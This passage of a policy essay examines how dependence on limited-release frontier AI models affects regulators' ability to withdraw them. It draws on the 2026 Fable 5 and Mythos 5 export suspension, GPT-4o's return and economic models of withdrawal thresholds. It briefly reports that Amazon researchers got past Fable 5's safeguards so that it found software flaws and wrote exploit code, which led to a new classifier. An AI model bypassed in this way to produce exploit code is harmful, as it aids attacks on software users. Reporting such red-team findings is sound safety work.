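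Audits are the strongest remedy in the model because *Δ* stands for truly independent checks. Burnat and Davidson accept that real audits can become a formality, since the auditor and the company may both benefit from looking rigorous. *Δ* would be close to zero for a vendor with such an auditor.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments and developers have withdrawn widely used models several times, which offers some evidence of how dependence works. Mythos 5 and the NSA's use of Mythos Preview are the only cases below that involve a limited release. Fable 5, ChatGPT in Italy and GPT-4o were public products, so they can show what happens when people lose a model but not whether a limited release made them dependent.

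On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive barring the company from giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States (Kahn, 2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to the National Law Review, this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

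The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

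On the day of the order, Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that such a narrow finding didn't justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". This is a clear example of a developer citing how widely a model is deployed to argue against withdrawing it. But the figure can only describe how many people had access, since hardly any of them could have become dependent on Fable 5 in three days.

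The government restored access in two steps. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners", according to the cybersecurity policy newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). On June 30, he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1.

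Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. The government got all this by withdrawing a model that was already public. This is the opposite of what the concern about dependence predicts, though the government acted before much dependence could form.

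### What users lost

The best measurement comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026). Hua followed 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days, and compared their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on the public site GitHub with those of 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

The developers switched almost at once. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of their pull requests listed it as the model used. During the suspension, that share fell to 0.9%, and 74.6% listed Opus 4.8. Having Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests that projects accepted within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, about the same as the 4.8 a day before the release.

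This is good evidence that three days of use created little dependence, but it has limits. More than 90% of the group's pull requests were accepted even before Fable 5 existed, so a better model had little room to raise that rate. In a sample Hua checked, authors had approved 95% of their own changes, so the measure could miss a drop in quality. Most of the developers also moved from one Anthropic model to another, using the same tools, so the result doesn't show how hard it would be to leave Anthropic.

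After Fable 5 came back, only 26.9% of the same developers' pull requests named it. People who depended on the model would probably have returned to it quickly. Price may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic limited how much of a subscription could go toward Fable 5, and the stricter classifier may have put off others.

Companies that had built Fable 5 into automated systems had a harder time because Anthropic gave them no notice. The State of AI, a newsletter, reported that running sessions failed with errors while new requests went to a weaker model. Anthropic's revenue growth also suffered in June, largely because of the restrictions, but had since recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, a press article from August.

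Glasswing partners might have been more dependent. They had used Mythos 5 for only three days, but many had worked with Mythos Preview for two months or longer. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, and IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* states that some American partners kept their preview access. If so, those partners could return to the older model, and the suspension didn't show how losing both would have affected them.

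### Pressure to restore access

Two days after the order, security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift it. SC Media counted 126 signatories, including 21 chief executives and at least 26 current and former heads of security. They argued that defenders needed good models to repair new and old code before attackers exploited it. They also warned that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026).

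The letter is clear evidence of pressure but poor evidence of dependence. Its signatories wrote that models like Mythos were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could do similar work. If they were right, the ban achieved little, but defenders also lost little. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, complained that the letter contradicted itself. He also pointed out that most defenders would still lack Mythos after the ban because Project Glasswing was exclusive.

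Lutnick gave safeguards as the reason for lifting the controls, and ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". He didn't cite the needs of existing users. Officials negotiated in private, so the letter may still have sped up their decision. It is also unclear why infrastructure operators got Mythos 5 back early. They may have needed it most, or they may have been the least likely to misuse it.

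### The NSA and the blacklisted supplier

The Defense Department had blacklisted Anthropic over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and, according to mobilenet.cz's *Horší než zbraň hromadného ničení. Některé modely Anthropicu jsou omezeny*, domestic surveillance. Yet in April, Axios reported that the NSA, which is part of the department, was using Mythos Preview.

This case involves a limited release and suggests that a restriction can fail when an agency wants a model badly enough, but it isn't good evidence of dependence. Axios published its report 12 days after Anthropic announced the model, which leaves little time for an agency to reorganise its work. More likely, the NSA wanted an ability that few other products offered. The blacklisting also came from a dispute over contract terms, not a finding that the model was unsafe, so the NSA's use of Mythos doesn't show that officials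 would ignore a safety problem.

Little is known about what the agency did with the model. A viral claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach by Mythos was based on a senator's account of what a general had told him. IBTimes UK describes the event as a planned test attack on government networks, and reports that the senator mentioned it to argue for more oversight, in the form of faster testing of models before release.

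The arrangement still creates a conflict of interest, because the NSA's director also decides which models the government's voluntary review covers. An agency that uses a model knows more about it than one that only reads test results, but it may be reluctant to do anything that would interrupt its access.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced a popular AI product offline in the country by ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information about their data and more control over it. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" four months before the order, but anyone could sign up, so it was not a limited release.

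The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days after ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy, then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that get around internet blocks during this period, so some of the recovery probably came from people who were still using ChatGPT.

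In a later study of more than 36,000 users, the same economists found more mixed results. During the ban, less experienced developers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. A short disruption is therefore weak evidence that people depend on a tool, since some may work better without it.

Hua notes that studies of the Italian ban compare having AI with not having it, whereas hers compares two models. That may be why the first days of the ban look so much worse than the Fable 5 suspension. ChatGPT had few well-known rivals in March 2023, while Fable 5's users could switch to Opus 4.8 in the same program. The Italian authority also got the changes it wanted despite ChatGPT's popularity, which is further evidence that regulators can act against a widely used product.

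### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best documented case of users reversing a model's withdrawal. It had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed the older model. OpenAI brought it back after users objected. The company later acknowledged that some people had needed more time to adapt their existing uses and that some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

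Wu collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep the model, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Users wrote about the relationship they had formed with the model through long use and about whether the replacement was good enough. The posts show why people objected but not how many did, because Wu searched for the campaign's own hashtag and one person can write hundreds of posts.

The dispute also concerned safety. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 led to less "unhealthy" emotional reliance than GPT-4o. It still restored GPT-4o, partly because users had grown attached to it. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive conversations to another model regardless of which one the user had chosen, and some users complained that this interrupted them.

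OpenAI reversed its withdrawal of GPT-4o because people were already using it, as the concern about dependence predicts. But OpenAI made that decision for itself, and a company that fears losing subscribers has different reasons from a regulator that fears public anger. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, while the campaign to keep it was going on.

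### How easily users switch

Other evidence suggests that many users can change models without much trouble. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead in capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. A customer who loses access to the best model can therefore usually find one nearly as good, and may soon find a better one.

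For some work, the leading model isn't noticeably better than earlier ones. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on open-ended business cases and found Fable 5 almost indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model. A consulting firm that lost access to Fable 5 would have lost little, though a security team might have lost more because Anthropic designed the model mainly for software work.

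Many large customers have prepared for such changes. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites a survey by the venture capital firm a16z in which 81% of enterprises used three or more families of models. Using several families makes it easier to change supplier, but it doesn't prove that a firm can move any particular task to another model. A firm might use one model for code, another for customer service and a third for translation, and have no tested replacement for any of them.

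Spending data support the same conclusion. Willison relays July figures from Ramp, a business credit card issuer, in which Opus 4.8 took 28% of customers' spending on Anthropic's models, well ahead of Fable 5. Opus 5, released in late July, soon overtook Fable 5 too. Anthropic also acted as if its customers could leave. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol became generally available, Anthropic again extended the period in which subscribers got Fable 5 at no extra cost, which Willison (2026) attributed to the new competition.

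a16z reports a less reassuring pattern, that users switch when a model makes something new possible and then don't switch back. The firm invests in AI companies, and Hua's developers mostly did the reverse, since they stayed with the older model after Fable 5 returned. Still, the pattern would matter most for limited releases, because developers restrict the models that can do something new. The early partners would then be the customers with the fewest alternatives, at least until a rival caught up.

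Frequent changes in which supplier leads also don't reduce the harm of losing access to every model. A company that rotates among three suppliers can lose any one of them without much disruption, but it would lose all three at once if a government restricted all models above a certain level of cyber capability.

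## When a regulator should decide, and what delay costs

The more users would lose if a system were withdrawn, the more confident a regulator should be that it is harmful before withdrawing it. A simple calculation gives the confidence required.

### The withdrawal threshold

The numbers in this example don't describe any real system. Suppose a system will bring society a benefit *B* if it is safe and do harm *H* if it is harmful. Withdrawing it imposes a total switching cost *C* on existing users. *C* excludes the benefits they forgo, because *B* already covers those.

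If *p* is the probability that the system is harmful, keeping it is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH* on average, and withdrawing it is worth −*C*. The regulator should therefore withdraw it when

*p* > (*B* + *C*)/(*B* + *H*)

With *B* = 100 and *H* = 300, the threshold is 25% if withdrawal causes users no loss, 50% if they lose 100 and 75% if they lose 200. If they lose 300, withdrawal never does better than keeping the system, even if the regulator is certain that the system is harmful.

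Now suppose the regulator starts with a 20% probability of harm and allows a limited release. A harmful system produces a warning 60% of the time, and a safe one 10% of the time. A warning therefore raises the probability of harm to 60%, while no warning lowers it to 10%. At 60%, keeping the system loses 140 on average, so the regulator should withdraw it after a warning only if *C* is below 140.

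Without the trial, the regulator would release the system for good, since 20% is below every threshold above, and society would gain 20 on average. The trial improves on that only if a warning would change the decision:

| Users' cost of withdrawal (*C*) | Best response to a warning | Average result with the trial | Gain from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Withdraw | 48 | 28 |
| 100 | Withdraw | 28 | 8 |
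| 140 | Either | 20 | 0 |
| 200 | Keep | 20 | 0 |

In the last row, the partners find the same faults and report them just as honestly, but the trial is worthless because it is too late to act on the report.

A small release helps because *C* depends on both the number of users and how dependent each one is. If each partner would lose 1, the regulator could still act on the warning with 50 partners, who would lose 50 in total, but not with 200, who would lose 200. Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in its first two months.

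### Why waiting for proof can fail

A regulator that is unsure after one warning may want to wait for another. In the example, a second independent warning raises the probability of harm to 90%, which justifies withdrawal at any cost *C* below 260. A third raises the probability to 98% and the limit to about 293. Further evidence cannot raise the limit above 300, but *C* can grow for as long as people keep building on the system.

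This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology. A technology is easiest to control early on, when people know least about its effects. By the time they understand those effects, they have often built too much around the technology to change it easily.

Delaying release also does harm, because people go without a system that is probably safe. Suppose a month of laboratory testing could produce the same warning before anyone used the system, and took up a tenth of the system's useful life. The average result would be about 43. A limited release does better only if *C* stays below 24. So if a laboratory test can find a fault, it is usually better to look for the fault in the laboratory, even if that delays release somewhat.

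The example also helps us judge the American order against Fable 5. The government acted while *C* was still small, so it didn't need strong evidence. But *H* should include only the harm that withdrawal would prevent, and Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same flaws. If so, withdrawal would have prevented little harm. If *H* were 50 instead of 300, the government would have needed a probability of 67% even with *C* at zero. Anthropic's argument about what other models could do was therefore stronger than its argument about how many people had access.

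### A contained trial, then a decision

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) provides the most direct support for limited release in economic theory. Under its proposal, a regulator first chooses between immediate release to everyone and a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator either allows general release or orders withdrawal.

The model has one developer, many identical households and two periods. Using the system can harm the user and everyone else, and the harm to others grows with the number of users. Nobody knows how large the harms are, but the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society. The developer also bears little or none of the harm to others.

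The regulator should allow immediate release if the expected value to each user, less the expected harm to that user, is at least as large as the expected harm to others. Otherwise it should require a trial. A trial with *m* participants reveals useful information with probability

(*m*/*κ*)^*α*

where *κ* is the number of participants that would guarantee an answer and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the value of extra participants falls. The best size for the trial is

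*m* = *κ* × (*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*))

up to a maximum of *κ*. *N* is the population. *Λ* is the gain per person that society can expect later if the trial is informative, divided by the expected loss from each participant now, with a weight for how much the later period matters.

For example, suppose the population is a million, *κ* = 10,000, *α* = 0.5 and both periods have equal weight. If the expected later gain is 1 per person and the expected loss is 100 per participant, the best trial has 2,500 participants and a 50% chance of giving an answer. Its total expected loss is 250,000 and its total expected gain is 500,000. A trial with 10,000 participants would be certain to give an answer, but its expected loss would equal its expected gain.

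A developer left to choose the size of its trial would usually make it too large. If it put the expected loss at 50 per participant instead of 100, it would include all 10,000 participants. So a regulator that approves a limited release but lets the developer set its size may lose most of the benefit.

Guerreiro and colleagues considered whether a tax could do the same job. One option is to tax the developer for the harm its system actually causes. But if the regulator expects harm of 60 and the developer expects 15, the developer will release a system worth 40 because it expects to pay only 15. Limited liability makes this worse, since a company can't pay for damage beyond its means.

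Another option is to tax expected harm in advance. To set this tax correctly, the regulator would need to know the developer's true beliefs, because the tax should be lower for a developer that already worries about harm to itself. Developers would then exaggerate their worry to lower their tax. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because it works whatever the developer believes.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) reached the two-stage conclusion in an earlier version of the paper, more than a year before Project Glasswing. The 2026 version presents Glasswing as an example of the trial the model predicts. Glasswing fits the model only loosely, because it mainly gave defenders a head start. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview was closer in one respect, because the government influenced how many users had access before general release. But the model assumes that the results of a trial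 are public, and nobody has published what officials learned from the 13-day preview.

If the trial produces no information, the regulator in the model doesn't allow general release, because the risk that justified the trial is still there. Real previews, by contrast, tend to expand to more users unless someone reports a problem. That is reasonable if partners looked hard for faults and found none, but not if nobody looked.

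The model's main weakness is its assumption that the regulator can withdraw the system after the trial without any loss, leaving users no worse off than if they had never had it. When release is irreversible, a trial has no role in the model, and the regulator just compares expected benefits and harms at the start.

Limited releases usually fall between these extremes. Partners may be unable to stop using a system that the rest of the public has yet to start using, so even an irreversible trial could inform the decision on whether to release it to everyone else. If each extra participant added to the losses from stopping, the best trial would probably be smaller.

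### When an approval is costly to undo

*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models a regulator that decides whether to allow an activity, such as a merger between two firms. The activity's effect on society becomes known only if the firm goes ahead. The regulator can then order the firm to undo it at a cost *k*, which is central to the model.

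Suppose the activity turns out to do harm *h* in each period and has *n* periods left. The regulator should undo it only if the remaining harm, *nh*, is greater than the cost of undoing it, *k*. If *k* = 100 and four periods are left, the regulator should leave in place an activity that does harm of 20 a period, because undoing it would cost 100 and prevent harm of only 80. Had the regulator known about the harm beforehand, it should have refused the activity.

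The regulator should refuse an activity at the start only if it expects the activity to do more harm than good and the cost of undoing it is above a certain level. Below that level, it can be worth allowing an activity that looks harmful on average to find out whether it is.

The earlier illustration has the same pattern. If the initial probability of harm is raised to 30%, releasing the system permanently would lose 20 on average, and a trial is worthwhile only if *C* is below 108. After a warning during the trial, however, withdrawal is right at any *C* below 188. If *C* is 150, the regulator will be right to withdraw after a warning but should never have allowed the trial, so a correct decision to withdraw doesn't show that the limited release was a good idea.

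Greater uncertainty makes a trial more attractive in this model. When the possible outcomes are spread more widely around the same average, the regulator gains more from being able to continue a release that goes well and stop one that goes badly. This argument assumes that harm arrives gradually, so it is weak for a system that might do most of its damage at once, before the regulator could stop it.

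A trial is also more worthwhile when a model will stay in use for longer, because the regulator has more time to use what it learns. Frontier models don't stay in use for long. Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview after two months, so withdrawing one model may prevent only a few months of harm. But a successor can inherit the fault, and a regulator that assessed each model separately would then underestimate the harm every time.

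Ottaviani and Wickelgren also found that a regulator can do better by promising never to reopen an approval when the firm earns least from the outcomes that are best for society. In that case, the risk of reversal deters the firm from a project that would probably do good.

In one of their numerical examples, with amounts multiplied by 100, reversal costs 50 and has a one-in-six chance of happening. A firm with a profit level in the range they identify would lose about 3.5 on average if the regulator could reopen the case, and gain about 11 if it couldn't. Society would gain 79 from the project with later review and 75 without it. But the firm goes ahead only without later review, so if the regulator insists on keeping the power to reopen the case, society gains nothing from the project.

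The regulator could solve the problem by compensating the firm when it reverses an approval, which would keep both the project and the later review. If the regulator can't offer compensation, it could promise to be more lenient later, but outsiders would find this hard to check. They can easily see whether a regulator has reopened a case, but not whether it has applied the standard it promised.

Frontier developers have shown little sign of needing such a promise. The government withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic released improved versions of both in September. A smaller company might react differently, because it may not survive the loss of its only product. For the largest developers, though, the model is a weak argument against later review.

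The threat of later review can improve a firm's behaviour. A merged company may keep its prices low to convince the regulator that the merger was beneficial, and a developer might likewise strengthen its safeguards during a preview. This works only if the firms with the most beneficial products also have the most to gain from keeping them available. If dangerous products are the most profitable, their makers will have the strongest reason to imitate good behaviour.

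### Making withdrawal harder on purpose

A firm that expects a later review also has a reason to make reversal expensive. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, a firm that can choose the cost of reversal, *k*, sets it higher than is best for society. They cite Facebook's integration with WhatsApp, which it bought in 2014, as a change that would make a forced separation more expensive.

In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's basic model, the firm has to be careful about raising *k*, the cost of withdrawal, because it pays *k* itself if the regulator acts anyway. AI developers have less reason to be careful, since customers bear much of that cost. Ottaviani and Wickelgren expect a firm in that position to concentrate on raising the cost to others. Switching costs, which discourage customers from checking a vendor's work in Burnat and Davidson's model, would then also protect the vendor from its regulator.

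Developers have an incentive to make a model hard to withdraw, but it is difficult to prove that a developer acted on it. Free credits and close integration with a customer's software have this effect, but they also make the model more useful, so a developer may offer them for that reason alone. It would be stronger evidence if a developer sped up integration just before a review, or refused customers a cheap way to keep a second supplier.

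### Approval, withdrawal and liability

A regulator can require approval before release, order withdrawal afterwards or make the developer pay for harm. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares these tools in a model revised in 2021. In the model, the regulator sets its rules at the start. A firm can pay to test a product, which is either good or bad for society, before releasing it, and evidence continues to arrive while the product is on sale.

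An ideal regulator would require more confidence in a product to admit it than to leave it on sale. It would sometimes keep one on sale despite expecting a small loss, because withdrawal is final and stops the regulator from learning more about the product. So a regulator that waits after a mildly bad result isn't necessarily weak, but it needs to be learning something while it waits.

Without any rules, the firm in the model would skip testing, release at once and never withdraw. What should be done about this depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm:

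| Benefit to others if the product is good | Best combination of rules |
|---|---|
| None | Full liability is enough |
| Small | Approval and withdrawal at the ideal standards, plus partial liability |
| Large | Approval and withdrawal at more lenient standards, with no liability |

In the last row, the products that matter most get the most lenient treatment because the firm pays for all the testing but receives only part of the benefit. A firm that also faces strict standards and large damages may abandon a valuable product before finding out whether it works.

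Liability and withdrawal also affect testing differently, even if they take a bad product off the market at the same moment. A firm facing only withdrawal keeps what it earned before the withdrawal, while liability takes some of those earnings away. The firm facing only withdrawal therefore has more to gain from release and will test for longer before giving up. Henry and colleagues found that, when testing is cheap, this firm also releases its product on weaker evidence.

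In this model, leniency helps by keeping firms from giving up too early, and the largest AI developers show few signs of giving up. The large benefits that frontier models could bring are therefore not enough to show that they need lenient rules. Henry and colleagues accept that subsidies for testing would reduce the need for leniency. A government could pay for tests, or provide places to run them, without lowering its standards for release.

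Their results also reveal little about dependence, because withdrawing a product carries no penalty in the model. The regulator cares about how long a bad product stays on sale, but not about how many customers have built their work around it. Including the disruption to those customers would strengthen the case for checking before release.

### When the regulator can act only after release

In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus study a regulator that can't investigate a product until it is on sale. They call this the "pacing problem", which is close to Collingridge's dilemma. The firm could look for harms earlier, but that takes resources from development and makes success less likely.

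Once the product is on sale, the regulator can investigate within a fixed budget. If it learns how harmful the product is, it can ban it or allow it and impose a fine. If it learns nothing, it may be able to ban the product as a precaution, but it can't impose a fine without proof of harm.

The rules that are best for the regulator's own decisions give the firm no reason to look for harm. Suppose a product earns the firm 50. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows the product when nobody knows how harmful it is, and the firm keeps all 50. A firm that discovers and reveals the harm might pay a fine of 20 and keep only 30, so it does better by not looking.

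If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless the harm is known. The firm could now save its product by showing that the harm is tolerable. But under the rules that are best for the regulator, the firm pays the full 50 in fines, so it still gains nothing. If the maximum fine were 30, the firm would keep 20 and have a reason to investigate.

A developer that can widen access as long as nobody proves harm has little reason to ask its partners difficult questions, which is a serious problem for limited release as a way of learning. Figueroa and colleagues conclude that getting better information from firms may require rules that lead to some worse decisions by the regulator. For example, the regulator might need the power to ban a product without proof of harm, even when the expected harm is small. A milder version for limited release would be to hold access at its current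 level until the developer reports what its partners tested and found.

The model fits AI only in part. The American and British governments have tested frontier AI models before release, so their regulators can start with some evidence. The model also focuses on products that a firm can't easily change after learning they are harmful, such as asbestos, but Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards in less than three weeks. The model fits better for effects that build up slowly during use, such as staff no longer checking an AI system's work, because tests before release can't detect them and a new classifier won't remove them.

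### Counting users' losses or giving in to pressure

A regulator is doing its job if it leaves a harmful system in use because withdrawing it would do even more damage, but not if it does so out of fear of angry users or a powerful company. Outsiders may not be able to tell which reason led to the decision.

The threshold can separate the two. Suppose withdrawal would mean a loss of 100 for users and political trouble equivalent to a loss of 80 for the regulator. With the earlier numbers, the proper threshold is 50%, but a regulator that counts its own loss won't act below 70%. If the probability of harm is 60% after a warning, that regulator will leave the system in place when it should withdraw it.

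Outsiders can look for this by asking what the regulator counted. A hospital that can't read its scans for two weeks suffers a real loss. The developer's lost revenue is harder to count, because some of it goes to rivals when customers switch. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the firm's losses the same weight as everyone else's, but note that competition authorities in most countries count only consumers' welfare. If the firm bears the whole cost of reversal, such a regulator will ignore *k* and undo anything that harms consumers.

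Regulators can be too strict as well as too weak. Figueroa and colleagues assume that the regulator cares more about consumers than about profits, which leads it to investigate too much or ban too readily. So a regulator that keeps a product on sale is not necessarily giving in to industry.

Users' own view of their losses isn't always reliable either. Guerreiro and colleagues extend their model to cases where a system exploits people's biases and people buy it without considering the harm to themselves. In these cases, the researchers judge the result by how well off people actually are, not by what they were willing to pay. In the dispute over GPT-4o, users' distress at losing the model was real and belonged in *C*, but if unhealthy reliance was one of the model's harms, the attachment behind that distress was also part of *H*. A regulator that counted only the distress would be most lenient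 towards the systems that created the strongest reliance.

Compensation can reduce the pressure on a regulator, since users who expect payment have less reason to fight a withdrawal, but it doesn't reduce the total cost of rebuilding their software. It may raise that cost, because a company that expects full compensation has no reason to keep a second supplier ready.

### Why a rule fixed in advance can do better

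A regulator that makes the right decision when the time comes can still get a worse result than one that committed itself earlier, because users and developers prepare for the decision they expect.

Suppose users would lose 200 if the earlier system, with its 20% initial probability of harm, were withdrawn. After a warning, keeping the system loses 140 on average, which is less than 200, so a sensible regulator keeps it. Because everyone can foresee this, users don't prepare for withdrawal and the developer has no reason to help them prepare. The average result is 20, the same as without a trial.

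Now suppose the regulator announces before the release that it will withdraw the system after a warning, however much users would lose. Users believe it and spend a total of 5 keeping alternatives ready, which reduces their loss from withdrawal to 50. The average result rises to 33. The regulator can no longer weigh users' losses later, but its promise has made those losses much smaller.

The rule is also harder to manipulate. A developer gains nothing from making its customers dependent if the regulator will withdraw the system anyway. Ottaviani and Wickelgren similarly argue that a firm wouldn't raise the cost of reversal if the regulator could commit to punishing it for doing so. They doubt that this is practical, because the regulator may be unable to specify the right level in advance. A rule tied to a warning avoids that difficulty but needs a definition of a warning that outsiders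 can check. Anthropic's condition that safeguards "reliably prevent misuse" would be too vague.

Advance commitment by a regulator matters because reversing a decision causes losses. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the regulator does not need to commit, since withdrawal causes no loss and the best decision after the trial is the one it would have wanted from the start. Henry and colleagues find that commitment can matter even when withdrawal causes no loss, because the standards a firm expects affect how much it tests. The regulator may have to commit to strict standards to stop users from becoming dependent, or to lenient ones to stop a firm from abandoning a good product.

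A fixed rule also has drawbacks. In the example, 40% of the systems that produce a warning are safe, and the regulator must withdraw those too. The rule may make no provision for an emergency, such as a hospital that has no working alternative to the system. The regulator will then want to make an exception, and each exception will make the next announcement less believable.

An announcement that nobody believes is worse than no announcement if the regulator carries it out. Unprepared users lose 200 instead of 50, and the average result falls to 8. If the regulator backs down, the result is 20 again, but users have learned to ignore its warnings. To get the benefit of a strict rule, a government therefore has to convince users while they can still prepare easily. For a limited release, that means before the first partner starts work.

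## What happened with other products used before review

Frontier models are too new to show whether years of use weaken later control, but other products have a longer record. Americans used e-cigarettes, many medical tests, some cancer drugs and ride-hailing apps before regulators had fully reviewed them. Early use often slowed later control. Regulators still refused or withdrew many of these products, though, and some of the regulators' defeats resulted more from weak legal powers than from users' dependence on the products.

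None of these products was first released only to a few vetted customers. Any adult could buy an e-cigarette, and any doctor could prescribe the drugs. The cases are therefore better evidence about what happens once use has spread than about whether limiting the first release helps.

### E-cigarettes

A 2009 law requires companies to get authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new tobacco product. The law initially covered cigarettes and a few other products, and allowed the FDA to add more. E-cigarettes, which heat a nicotine liquid into a vapour, reached American shops in the mid-2000s, but the FDA didn't bring them under the law until 2016. It then let companies keep selling products already on the market while they prepared their applications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation*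 (2025), the final deadline for applying was September 9, 2020.

By 2015, more American high school students were using e-cigarettes than cigarettes. The number of young users peaked at 5 million in 2019, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court backs FDA in flavored e-cigarette denials* (2025). Health groups had meanwhile sued over 2017 FDA guidance that let products stay on sale without authorisation, and won. ACS CAN's *Holding FDA Accountable for Regulation of New Tobacco Products* (2026), an account by one of the plaintiffs, quotes the judge's finding that the delay had given manufacturers "a holiday from meeting the obligations of the law".

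During that case, the FDA's tobacco director, Mitch Zeller, warned the court that suddenly removing e-cigarettes could drive former smokers back to cigarettes. His warning supports the concern about dependence, because a regulator cited existing users as a reason not to take the products off the market. Zeller may also have been right, since limited testing had found far lower levels of toxins in some e-cigarettes than in cigarettes, and a former smoker who went back would probably have been worse off.

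Companies had applied for more than 6 million products by the deadline, and in 2021 the FDA denied more than a million applications, according to the National Law Review (2025). By January 2025 it had authorised 34 e-cigarettes, all tobacco or menthol flavoured. Two manufacturers argued that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied, but in April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of their case. Years of lenient treatment didn't give companies a legal right to keep selling, because the court held that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion isn't a "serious reliance interest" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes*, 2025).

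The number of young people using e-cigarettes fell by about two-thirds, to 1.63 million in 2024. CBS News' *Fruit-flavored e-cigarettes for adults OK'd by FDA* says the refusals were part of a wider crackdown credited with helping to cause the fall. The government had also raised the minimum age for buying tobacco products from 18 to 21, so it is hard to say how much the refusals contributed. Still, the fall is some evidence that regulators can reduce the use of a product after millions of people have started using it.

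Refusing a product did not take it off the market, however. *U.S. retail sales data show 86% of e-cigarette sales are for illegal products*, by the anti-tobacco group Truth Initiative, found that the 34 authorised products made up only 13.7% of the market. Reuters' *Illegal U.S. vape sales worth at least $2.4 billion in 2024* (2025) puts the unauthorised share at 35%, but it counts only flavoured disposables, while Truth Initiative counted all unauthorised products. Reuters also reported that sales of these disposables fell by a quarter from 2023 to 2024.

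Users also moved between products. In 2020 the FDA prioritised enforcement against flavoured e-cigarettes with replaceable cartridges, which young people preferred at the time. Their use of flavoured disposables then rose, and by 2025 two-thirds of students who vaped used disposables most often, while only 12% mainly used cartridges or pods. The restriction had less effect than it seemed to because a close substitute was on sale.

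### The reversal of 2026

In May 2026, the FDA authorised its first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, made by Glas. Users must prove their age with a government ID, and the device works only when connected to their phone. The FDA had previously expected sweet flavours to help adult smokers more than tobacco flavour did. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) describes an FDA memo showing that Glas's fruit flavours had no statistically significant advantage over tobacco flavour. The agency decided that Glas didn't need such an advantage because young people were unlikely to use the devices.

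Three days later, the FDA announced that it generally wouldn't prioritise enforcement against unauthorised e-cigarettes whose applications it had accepted and filed. To qualify, flavoured products also need an application with enough data for the FDA to evaluate them. The agency had previously stressed that a pending application gave companies no legal protection, according to Regulatory Oversight's *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Enforcement Discretion Policy for Certain ENDS* (2026).

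In its new guidance, *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026), the FDA gives limited resources as its reason and doesn't mention users who would miss the products. This reason has some support. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, reports that in 2025 the Attorney General told the bureau that helps enforce tobacco law to move resources to other priorities.

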